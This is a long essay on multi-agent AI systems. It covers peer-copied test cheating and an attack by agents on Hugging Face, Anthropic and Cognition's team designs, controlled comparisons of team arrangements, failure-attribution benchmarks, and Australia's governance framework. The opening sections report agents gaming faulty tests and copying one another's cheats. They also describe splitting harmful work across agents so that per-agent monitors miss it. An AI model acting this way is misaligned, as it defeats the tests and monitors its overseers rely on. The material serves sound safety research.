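One accepted cheat was enough to change most agents' behaviour. Even without an example, 33 per cent of agents in teams with an empty record cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to the statement that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents given that statement, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it.

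Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. When the automatic label was "rejected", most agents still copied the cheat, possibly because honest code gets the same label. Correct code fails the faulty test, so an agent learns little from the label about which approach is wrong. The agent can also still see from the rejected entry how to pass.

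Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a teammate's cheat was accepted than after. Among agents that read the same warning in the team chat, 20 per cent cheated when the teammate's cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent when the record marked it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

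Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but only to 12 per cent when planted honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, even with a planted cheat.

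### What the incident cannot show

More than 90 per cent of the established agents on the Hugging Face board joined the attack, but this figure doesn't show how much the board influenced them. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Most also had impossible tasks. To isolate the board's influence, OpenAI would have needed similar agents that had the same tasks but no board. Vaid had such comparisons because the experimenter decided what each agent saw. In some experiments, two groups saw identical code with different labels.

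The agents' own explanations cannot settle the matter either. Newport warns in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that a model's written reasoning may have little to do with how it reached its answer, so an agent that wrote "Peers doing it" may not have been responding to peer pressure. Vaid makes the same point about the agents in the experiments, many of which cited the acceptance as their reason for cheating, and treats the effect of changing the label as stronger evidence.

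The experiments don't show how readily agents would follow one another into a real attack. They all use programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The total of 20,111 counts the same agent again in each round, and about four-fifths of it comes from one model. Other OpenAI models also copied accepted cheats, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, however, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

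### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Anderson argues that safety often does not carry over from single agents to groups. A group can lack a property that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor or willing to accept correction. It can also have a dangerous ability that no member has alone.

A monitor that checks each agent separately can miss a fraud split between two agents. Suppose it flags any agent that both registers a new supplier and approves a payment to it. If one agent registers a false supplier and another approves the payment, the monitor flags neither. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude for espionage by dividing harmful work into parts that looked harmless. Anderson also cites Shen and colleagues' finding that teams drop ethical constraints a single agent would respect.

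The number of agents also matters. If one agent in 10,000 would leave the first note on a shared service, a tester who tries 500 agents separately has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing this. With 20,000 agents running at once, there is about an 86 per cent chance that at least one leaves a note, which the others can then find. Anderson complains that developers' published tests mostly examine agents one at a time, and so can't show how a group would develop.

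Copies of a model may also go wrong together, so Anderson recommends monitoring agents with a different model, preferably from a different family. Wijk and colleagues could not fully follow this advice. They had far too many transcripts to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. They noticed it adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

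Anderson cautions that it is still unclear how strongly the agents influence one another, and that the public did not yet know how much safety training the research model had received. Anderson also notes that other researchers have found harmful ideas spreading between agents fairly easy to contain at present. Anderson expects groups to drift towards more ambitious aims than their members started with, but concedes that the Hugging Face agents are mixed evidence for this, because they were still trying to pass their test even when they controlled other companies' computers.

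## One agent with the whole task or many with parts of it

An operator can avoid the problems of a group by giving the whole task to one agent. In the sales example, an agent that had read the spreadsheet itself would know which years to look up. In June 2025, two companies published opposite advice on this within a day of each other. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told builders to keep a task with a single agent, while Anthropic described a research product that sends out several at once. The choice resembles the one between factory and cottage, and in both debates it's easy to confuse which arrangement performs better with which is easier to oversee.

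### Anthropic's research system

When a user asks a question, a lead agent makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts subagents, usually three to five, which search at the same time. Each has its own context and sends back condensed findings. The lead agent reads them and decides whether to order more searches. At the end, a separate citation agent matches the report's claims to their sources.

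Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents led by Claude Opus 4 beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2 per cent on the company's own research test. One request was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, step by step, and failed.

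Anthropic's data also show that a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent: about 15 times as many as an ordinary chat, compared with about four times for the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in scores. Some of the 90.2 per cent gain may therefore have come from extra computation rather than from the division of labour. Anthropic largely agrees, and presents division as a way to use more tokens than one context can hold.

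Some early failures came from poor delegation. When the lead agent told its subagents only to "research the semiconductor shortage", one studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others ran the same searches on supply chains in 2025. Early versions also started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

Anthropic had the lead agent give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. Under Anthropic's rules on effort, a simple fact needs one agent and three to ten tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents, and complex research might need more than ten. A research subagent needs much longer instructions than a Yorkshire spinner, who could work from a weight of wool and a yarn count.

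### Cognition's case for one agent

Walden Yan's *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025) makes Cognition's argument with an example. An orchestrator must build a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. It asks one subagent for the moving background and another for the bird. The first misunderstands and draws something like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original.

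Giving both subagents the user's original request would help, but they could still choose different visual styles. Yan's principle is that "actions carry implicit decisions". The subagent that draws the pipes decides the width of the gap, and the one that draws the bird decides the bird's size. If neither knows what the other chose, the bird may not fit through the gap, even though an inspector would find nothing wrong with either part.

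Yan therefore advised builders to share full traces instead of short messages, and to start with one agent that works through the steps in order. If the agent's history grows too long, another model can compress it into the main events and decisions, though Yan admits that this is hard to do well. A single agent on a long task then works partly from summaries and can lose the kind of detail that a subagent never received.

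The essay relies on examples rather than measurements. Its best practical example is the coding agents of 2024, which often had a large model describe a change and a small model rewrite the file. The small model misread slight ambiguities in the description, and many builders later gave both jobs to one model. Cognition still opposed multi-agent systems in September 2025, when jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compared splitting a task to a game of telephone.

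The two companies disagreed less than their titles suggest. Anthropic's subagents mostly read, and Anthropic itself called most coding a poor fit for teams of agents. Having two agents read the same pages wastes money, but if two agents make conflicting choices while coding, somebody has to repair the result.

### What the companies did next

Ten months later, Yan reported in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that Cognition was using teams of agents after all, usually with only one agent writing the code while the others searched, advised or reviewed. A reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes that Devin proposes, and about 58 per cent of those bugs are severe.

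The reviewer works best when it has not seen the coding agent's context, which reverses the earlier advice to share everything. The reviewer has to work out what the code does from the code itself, so it may question an instruction that the coding agent accepted, such as a user's request for something insecure. It also starts with a short context, and models tend to reason less well as their contexts fill up. The coding agent, which has the user's wishes in its context, then decides which reported bugs matter.

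Cognition also has manager agents that divide larger projects among several Devins. The managers tended to give overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and agents acted as if the others could see the same information. Subagents did not pass on findings that would have helped the rest of the team. Yan still calls free-form networks of agents "mostly a distraction" and notes that the impressive demonstrations, such as a 100,000-line compiler, had a simple test of success that most software lacks.

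Anthropic moved further towards teams. According to *Claude Code Swarms* (2026), Anthropic's coding tool gained a feature in February 2026 that lets a lead agent delegate to teammates, which build in parallel and coordinate with one another. The run Martin describes, in which 1,000 agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem, also had a lead agent, and the software reminded it 19 times how much time was left. After its swarm experiments, Anthropic concluded that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with defined inputs and outputs, and have trouble when they must work as long-lived peers. The two companies now largely agree on this.

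### Google's controlled comparison

A company that compares its new team with its old single agent usually changes several things at once. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, kept the tools, instructions and computing budget the same and changed only the model and the arrangement. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. The five arrangements were:

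- one agent;
- three independent agents, whose answers a final step joined without comparing them;
- three subagents under an orchestrator, with up to five rounds of work;
- three agents that debated as equals for three rounds;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some messages between subagents.

The table gives the average percentage of tasks that three of these arrangements completed. The whole numbers are approximate.

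| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Subagents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |

Averaged over the six benchmarks, one agent completed 45.5 per cent of tasks and the orchestrated team 44.0 per cent. Although the averages were close, the team did 81 per cent better than the single agent in finance and 50 per cent worse in Minecraft. Debating agents did slightly better than one agent at web research and office work, completing 34.7 and 66.4 per cent of tasks respectively.

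In the finance tasks, separate subagents could study the news, a company's official filings and its operations at the same time. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and examined none of them in depth.

To make a diorite wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on the crafting grid and crafted the wall. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another, so only the third agent did anything necessary. In this kind of task, each move also changes which moves are possible next, so agents cannot work on it in parallel.

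### How far errors grew

The study's best-known figures are that errors grew 17.2-fold among independent agents and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues estimated these factors from the tokens in the traces, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures caused. The teams could not have given 17 or even four times as many wrong answers, because single agents already failed more than half the tasks.

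Final results differed much less. On the table's averages, independent agents failed about 62 per cent of tasks and a single agent failed 54.5 per cent, a ratio of 1.14. The orchestrated team's ratio was 1.03. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure. Once they accounted for other features of the arrangements, the larger factors did not significantly predict how well a team did.

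An orchestrator may still catch some mistakes. Kim and colleagues reported that the rate at which agents overlooked facts they had already established was 8.3 per cent with an orchestrator and 24.1 per cent among independent agents. More communication did not always help, as misunderstandings between agents rose from 1.8 per cent under an orchestrator to 12.4 per cent in the hybrid.

### Which tasks are worth dividing

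How much the parts of a task depend on one another seems to matter most. Kim and colleagues rated their finance and Minecraft tasks as almost equally complex, yet dividing the work greatly improved results in finance and greatly worsened them in Minecraft. Teams also seemed less suited to tasks that need many tools, though this pattern is weaker.

A third consideration is how well one agent already does. In Kim and colleagues' fitted equation, the benefit of adding agents is roughly proportional to

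0.040 − 0.236*z*,

where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which a single agent's score exceeds the average. The benefit disappears at *z* = 0.040 ÷ 0.236 ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a single agent that succeeds about 45 per cent of the time. This makes sense, since an agent that rarely fails leaves little for a team to improve.

The exact threshold is less certain than the paper suggests. Kim and colleagues call it their most robust finding, but the 0.236 is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for similarities between results on the same benchmark. A different term remains significant, but it shows only that scores are higher on tasks that a single agent does well. The threshold has more support from a simpler check, in which it held in 94 per cent of 16 further combinations of model and benchmark, with 20 tasks in each.

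The budget also matters. Each trial used an average of only 4,800 reasoning tokens, whatever the number of agents. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew much faster than the number of agents, *n*:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>.

By this formula, ten agents would need about 157 turns, which leaves about 30 tokens per turn. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns, so it had more than 600 tokens per turn. This helps explain why teams of more than three or four agents ran short. The 1,000 agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem produced about two billion tokens, or two million per agent, so the limit on team size in Google's study may not apply to operators who can pay for more tokens.

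Coordination still takes more work as the team grows. If every agent talks to every other, eight agents form 28 pairs and 16 form 120. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested teams of agents that build web applications and found that tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and rose in larger teams. This does not show that teams of eight built the best applications.

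### Equal budgets and newer models

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect one agent to win when budgets are equal. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything in a single agent's context, and *M* a message that somebody writes from *C*. A message cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it came from, so

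*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the file reader reports that sales rose by 40 per cent but leaves out the years. An agent with the whole spreadsheet could write the same note and answer from that alone, so it never has to do worse than an agent that receives only the note. It can also look at the years.

The argument assumes that one agent can hold all the material and use it perfectly. Anthropic's searchers together read more than one context can hold, so the single agent in that comparison never has all of *C*. Models also miss things in long contexts. If an agent overlooks half of what it has, a good note from another agent that read a small part carefully may be more useful than the full material.

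Tran and Kiela tested four models and five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens of reasoning, one agent averaged 39.0 per cent, debating agents 38.0 and a chain of workers 37.6. With larger budgets, a single agent was best or statistically tied for best, and it used fewer tokens. Teams did better with 100 tokens, but neither arrangement produced useful reasoning at that budget. The single agent's lead is small, but it suggests that much of the advantage other studies found for teams came from extra computation.

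Kim and colleagues later tested three newer models on web research. The best team scored 48 per cent against a single agent's 45 with GPT-5.2, 50 against 36 with Gemini 3.0 Pro, and 48 against 34 with Gemini 3.0 Flash. Teams were still useful with better models, at least for this task. Their equation had correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87 per cent of earlier test cases, but it wrongly predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three new models.

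Whether splitting the work helps can also depend on planning. In Żywot and colleagues' system, splitting lowered the score on GAIA from 15.2 to 12.7 per cent when the models did no explicit reasoning. When the orchestrator reasoned first, splitting raised the GAIA score from 21.8 to 23.0 per cent, and the score on competition mathematics from 40 to 55 per cent. They conclude that builders should prioritise the orchestrator. In web research, however, Kim and colleagues found that a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did slightly better than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents, so the best place for the stronger model probably depends on the task.

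### Which arrangement is easier to oversee

These comparisons score the finished answers. They do not measure how long a person would take to find mistakes or how many the person would miss, so they are indirect evidence about oversight.

One agent leaves a single chronological record. Someone who wonders why it searched for growth from 2015 to 2020 can scroll back to the spreadsheet. A team's record is longer and has branches. Kim and colleagues counted 27.7 turns under an orchestrator, nearly four times as many as with one agent. Anthropic's token figures show roughly the same ratio.

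Anthropic found it hard to diagnose failures in its team of research agents. Users complained that agents missed obvious information, and engineers could not tell whether the searches, the sources or the tools were at fault until they added full tracing. The engineers also monitor patterns in the agents' decisions, but they do not read the conversations, to protect users' privacy. This monitoring might show that an agent searched unusually often, but not that it misread a page. People who tested the system noticed that it chose content farms over academic papers, a fault the automated tests had missed.

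The lead agent in that system also could not redirect a subagent that had gone wrong partway through its work. It had to wait for each batch of subagents to finish, much as a merchant had to wait for the yarn. A single agent needs watching too. On a customer page published by Anthropic, Cognition says that much of its engineering goes into noticing when an agent is going off track and steering it back. This is presumably easier with only one agent to follow.

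Dividing a task gives an overseer more places to check. Tran and Kiela point out that a single agent keeps its intermediate steps inside one line of reasoning, whereas a chain of subagents must write them as messages. A person can test those messages one by one, though writing them may reduce accuracy somewhat. An operator can also limit each subagent's permissions, for example by letting the searcher read web pages but not edit files. An agent that does the whole task needs all the permissions at once.

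Final checks become less useful in either arrangement as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, found that a single pass or fail at the end is less and less informative, so researchers are turning to signals from individual steps. For long tasks that change files or records, Anthropic judges the final state, because agents can reach the same result by different valid routes, and adds checkpoints along the way.

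Cognition's use of a reviewer agent suggests that an operator can have one agent make a whole product and another inspect it. But Yan does not say how many of the reviewer's reports were false alarms, how many bugs it missed, or how many a reviewer with the coding agent's full context would have found. Yan also assumes that two copies of a model share few harmful biases, which is optimistic given how alike the copies in Anthropic's swarms behaved.

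A direct test of oversight would plant the same mistakes in work by one agent and work by a team, give reviewers equal time with each, and count how many mistakes the reviewers found in each. It would also have to include mistakes in how the task was split, which only the team can make.

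## Finding which subagent caused a failure

One cloth could contain yarn from many spinners, so a merchant who found a thick stripe often could not tell whose yarn had caused it. An operator of AI agents can store every word they exchange, but somebody still has to work out which agent went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. The leading automatic methods in 2026 identify the right step only about half the time.

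### Labelling 184 failures

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built Who&When, the first benchmark for this problem. They ran teams of agents on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of realistic research tasks, and kept the 184 runs that failed. In 126 of these, an algorithm had designed the team for that particular question, and the run lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of up to five agents, and lasted up to 130 steps.

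Three experts divided the logs among themselves and labelled each failure with one agent, one step and a reason. They were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed those until everyone agreed. The work took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure.

Each label marks the run's decisive error. Suppose someone corrects one step, leaves everything before it unchanged and lets the later steps adjust. If the task then succeeds, the error at that step was decisive. Several errors in a run may qualify, so the label goes to the earliest:

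*t*<sub>first</sub> = the smallest *t* for which *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ<sub>*t*</sub>) = 0,

where τ is the original run, τ<sub>*t*</sub> is the same run with step *t* corrected, and *Z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. A mistake that a teammate later repairs does not count. The experts had to imagine the corrected runs, and their guidelines told them to pick one agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

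### Three ways to search a trace

Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had the model GPT-4o look for the errors in three ways:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- Step by step: the model reads from the beginning and stops at the first step it thinks is wrong.
- Binary search: the model decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this with the chosen half until one step is left.

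A log of 128 steps takes seven questions with binary search and up to 128 with the step-by-step method. The table shows how often each method was right when the model was not given the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| All at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
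| Step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Binary search | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |

Reading the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, probably because the model could compare all the agents' behaviour. But on the generated teams, choosing at random found the right step more often than any of the three methods. A combined method, in which the model first named an agent and then checked only that agent's steps, found the right step in 12 per cent of Magentic-One's runs, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the log once.

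The methods were more useful when their results were combined across many failures. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the one that most often caused failures, which may be all a builder needs to decide what to improve first.

### An ambiguity at step 1 and an error at step 6

In the sales example, suppose the company's sales rose from £100 million in 2015 to £140 million in 2020, while its industry grew by 8 per cent a year. A team leaves the following trace.

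| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Asks the file reader for the company's sales growth |
| 2 | File reader | Reports growth of 40 per cent |
| 3 | Orchestrator | Asks the searcher for the industry's growth |
| 4 | Searcher | Reports growth of 8 per cent a year |
| 5 | Orchestrator | Sends both results to the coder and asks which grew faster |
| 6 | Coder | Reports that the company did, by 32 percentage points |

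The company's 40 per cent growth was over five years, or about 7 per cent a year, so the industry grew faster. The request at step 1 did not specify whether the file reader should report total or yearly growth. The file reader and the searcher each chose a sensible interpretation and reported a true figure.

The coder makes the first false statement in the trace. A model that checks the steps in order will probably find nothing wrong with the first five and stop at the sixth. Binary search is likely to end there too, because the earlier steps look fine. A model that reads the whole log can see that the final answer is wrong and that the coder produced it.

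The decisive error is at step 1, where the orchestrator did not request yearly growth. If it had, the file reader would have reported 7 per cent and the same coder would have compared the figures correctly. A better coder would not have fixed the problem, because it would still have lacked the spreadsheet and the years and could only have asked for them.

In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a similar failure in a real run. A team of agents had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula in the first quarter of 2024. The web agent fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, but the mistake became apparent only at step 11. A small model given the trace attributed the failure to a programming error by the coding agent at step 6.

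Models often blame a step that came after the one that caused the failure. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) found that many of GPT-5.1's answers named a later step on the right chain of events, such as the one that checked or submitted the result. In *DataTrace* (2026), which tests agents on tracing faults in data to their source, GPT-5 was right 88 per cent of the time when the cause was one link from the symptom and 67 per cent when it was three links away. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 38 to 6 per cent over the same distance. This matters for Who&When because the decisive error there tends to come early, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026).

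### Rerunning a failure

In *AgenTracer*, a model given the right answer proposes a small correction to the first step of a failed run, and the system reruns the task from there. If the task still fails, the model tries the second step, and so on until a correction makes the run succeed, which identifies the step that caused the failure. The system also corrupts one step of a successful run and keeps the result if the run then fails, because the cause of that failure is already known. Zhang, Wang and colleagues collected more than 2,000 labelled failures in these two ways and used them to train a small model to find errors.

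Reruns can also mislead, because the same agents may fail once and succeed the next time. Suppose a system succeeds in 30 per cent of reruns without any correction. If a tester makes useless corrections to ten steps and reruns the task once after each, the chance that at least one rerun succeeds is 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 97 per cent. The tester therefore needs several reruns with each correction and several without it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that only a test of this kind can establish a cause, because reading a finished transcript cannot separate what caused the failure from what accompanied it.

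Most of the new methods of 2026 still rely on reading the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, which works back from the wrong answer to find which steps supplied the information behind it. It then shortlists up to four steps and has a model judge whether repairing each would have made the run succeed. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which learns what successful runs look like, picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps and passes them to another method. *ReCast* (2026) trains a classifier on a language model's internal activity as it processes the log.

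| Method | Agent, generated teams | Step, generated teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer (2025) | 64% | 37% | 64% | 21% |
| EMFA (2026) | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| DuoTrace with an earlier method, CORRECT (2026) | 72% | 59% | 72% | 31% |
| ReCast (2026) | – | 45% | – | 33% |

Across all 184 failures, DuoTrace and CORRECT together found the right agent in 72 per cent of cases and the right step in 50 per cent. But every method in the table misses about two-thirds or more of the decisive steps in Magentic-One's runs, which are usually longer. A newer general model does not solve this by itself. In *ReCast*'s tests, GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, found 32 per cent of the decisive steps for generated teams and 19 per cent for Magentic-One.

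Scores also vary widely between benchmarks. On the newer Who&When Pro, ReCast found 91 per cent of the steps that caused failures after training on other runs from that benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna found 64 per cent without that training, so the benchmark itself seems easier.

Errors are also hard to find when one agent does the whole task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs by single agents. The best model found it in 27 per cent of failed software-repair runs and 32 per cent of failed computer-use runs. One difficulty is that a mistake makes further mistakes more likely. In software repair, an agent's next step was wrong 3 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40 per cent of the time after a wrong one. Most errors late in a run resulted from earlier ones,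 yet the last step looked correct in 84 per cent of failed runs. About 43 per cent of the failures had no single turning point.

### Complete records and disputed causes

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not everything in its context. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21 per cent of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete traces. When their main method could see only outputs, it identified the responsible agent in 54 per cent of failures and the decisive step in 17 per cent. With the full traces, these figures rose to 66 and 30 per cent. Letting the method rerun parts of the task raised its step accuracy only to 33 per cent. Operators should store agents' inputs as well as their outputs, but even with complete traces the method missed the decisive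 step in most failures.

Chen and colleagues also assign blame differently. They blame a reviewer that missed a mistake it was supposed to catch, because the team could still have recovered until the review. Suppose a reviewer had approved the coder's answer at a seventh step without checking it, as reviewers in Anthropic's teams sometimes did. Under this rule, the decisive error would move from step 1 to step 7, even though the rest of the trace was the same.

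Experts given the same instructions still disagree about which step caused a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts labelled 289 failures separately, without having to reach a consensus. They differed over the failing step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. One expert might expect a team to search the web first and mark its early programming as a mistake, while another would accept either approach. The researchers argue that models score badly on benchmarks like Who&When mainly because each failure has only one permitted answer. When they sampled a model's answers several times, the answers included many of the steps that the experts had named. This is useful to a developer who wants a list of places to look, though several guesses are also more likely than one to include an expert's answer.

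Developers can also compare a failed run with a successful one instead of examining the failed run alone. Yan and colleagues built a tool that marks the points at which a run has obtained necessary information, however it got there, so a developer can line up the two runs. In the sales example, the comparison would show that the failed run, unlike successful ones, never established which period the growth figure covers, even though the first five steps contain no false statement.

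### Specification, coordination and verification

The MAST study, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), examines which kinds of failure are common. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), the study's dataset covers 1,642 traces from seven systems, and the study sorts failures into 14 kinds in three groups.

| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
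| Specification and system design | 44% | Disobeying the task's instructions, having no clear stopping point |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Failing to ask for clarification, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification | 24% | Checking too little, approving a wrong result |

The coordination and verification shares appear in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), and I calculated the share in the first row by subtracting the other two from 100%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* presents those two shares as rates for its own agents, but they match the figures in the revised MAST study.

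The sales failure could go in either of the first two groups, because the orchestrator gave a vague instruction and the file reader did not ask what it meant. The shares therefore depend partly on which fault a labeller chooses to record. A label also does not show that the fault caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* quotes the MAST study's own finding that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs".

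Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that some of their failure categories, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Separate contexts also cause other failures, such as an agent never discovering what another can do.

### Joint output

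Economists met a similar problem in teams of people. In "Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization" (1972), Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described two men loading heavy cargo onto trucks together. An employer can weigh the cargo but cannot tell how much each man contributed. A man who works less hard gets all the benefit of the easier work but shares the resulting loss with his partner.

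Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who watches how the men work and can change their pay or replace them. To discourage the monitor from slacking too, the monitor keeps whatever is left after paying everyone else. This resembles theories that explain the factory by supervision, but it fits spinning poorly because a merchant could weigh and measure each spinner's yarn separately. Joint output became a problem only after the weaver had combined the yarn into cloth.

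Bengt Holmström's "Moral Hazard in Teams" (1982) showed why dividing a team's output among its members cannot give all of them full incentives. Suppose two partners share their output equally. An extra hour's work by either partner adds 10 shillings to the output and takes effort that the partner values at 6 shillings. The hour is worth working, but the partner would receive only 5 shillings for it and so doesn't work it.

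For a team of *n* people with output *x*, let *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) be the amount paid to member *i*. A member has the full incentive to produce another shilling only if that member's own pay rises by a shilling, so every member needs

*s*<sub>*i*</sub>′(*x*) = 1.

But if the payments always add up to the output, their rates of increase must add up to one:

*s*<sub>1</sub>′(*x*) + … + *s*<sub>*n*</sub>′(*x*) = 1.

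With two or more members, the two conditions cannot both hold. Holmström proposed an outsider who lets the team keep its output if it reaches a target and takes some or all of it if the team falls short. Anyone who works less then risks losing much more than a share of the missing output. The outsider does not have to watch anyone work, but honest members may lose their pay through bad luck or someone else's mistake.

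### Rewards in training and repairs in use

Holmström's limit does not apply when a developer trains a team of agents, because the rewards are numbers the developer uses to adjust the models, not shares of a fixed sum of money. Three agents can each receive a reward of 1 for the same success.

The difficulty that Alchian and Demsetz described remains. Suppose a task needs correct work from a searcher, a file reader and a coder, and each is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. When the searcher is right, the team still fails 36 per cent of the time, since 1 − 0.8<sup>2</sup> = 0.36. If all three receive the team's score, that share of the searcher's correct work is marked as failure. The searcher still scores better on average when it is right, but it learns more slowly than it would if scored on its own work.

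Researchers call the problem of separating the agents' contributions credit assignment. One common approach compares the team's score with the score it would have had if one agent had done something standard instead:

contribution of agent *i* = *G*(actual run) − *G*(run with agent *i*'s action replaced),

where *G* is the team's score. If the team succeeds with the searcher's result and fails with a blank page in its place, the searcher's contribution is 1. If the orchestrator would have found the answer anyway, the contribution is 0. Measuring this takes extra runs, and chance affects each of them. *AgenTracer* describes credit assignment as a long-standing topic in training several agents together, but a largely unexplored one for teams of language models.

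Attribution methods could supply these rewards, but a wrong attribution would train the wrong agent. In the sales example, a penalty for the coder would leave the orchestrator's vague requests uncorrected. The attribution model also needs a training reward that it can't earn by approving every step. Rahman and colleagues found that most steps in a long run are correct, so a model that does this can look accurate. Averaging its accuracy on correct steps and on incorrect steps would have given it 0.5, so they multiplied the two accuracies, which gave it zero for its judgement of the steps.

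Once training is over, a subagent usually gains neither money nor rest by doing less, so blame cannot deter it, although it may have learned bad habits in training. At this stage, tracing a failure to its source is useful because the builder then knows what to repair. Zhang, Wang and colleagues fed their model's diagnoses back to three existing systems and, without retraining the agents, raised performance by 4.8 to 14.2 per cent. In the sales example, the repair is to change the orchestrator's instructions.

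## Who can inspect: Australia's 2026 framework for multi-agent systems

A company can rewrite a faulty orchestrator's instructions only if it owns the orchestrator. In the sales example, one operator ran every agent. If a supplier had run the searcher, the operator could have complained about a wrong growth rate but could not have read the searcher's trace or changed how the searcher worked. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, classify systems by how far one organisation's authority reaches. They wrote the report at the Gradient Institute for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, which released it in August 2026 as the first publication of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

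### Three tiers and four practices

In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent and can impose any control. In the second, agents from several organisations work under shared rules, set jointly by the members or by a party such as a marketplace. In the third, agents interact on the open internet with no common authority, and each organisation has to assume that a stranger's agent may be hostile.

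A system's tier depends on whichever pair of interacting agents shares the least governance, so a company can leave the first tier without noticing. An insurer might build a claims system for human customers, then receive a claim from a customer's own AI agent. The insurer can then no longer inspect or correct every agent in the system.

Reid and colleagues find four governance practices under strain when agents work together:

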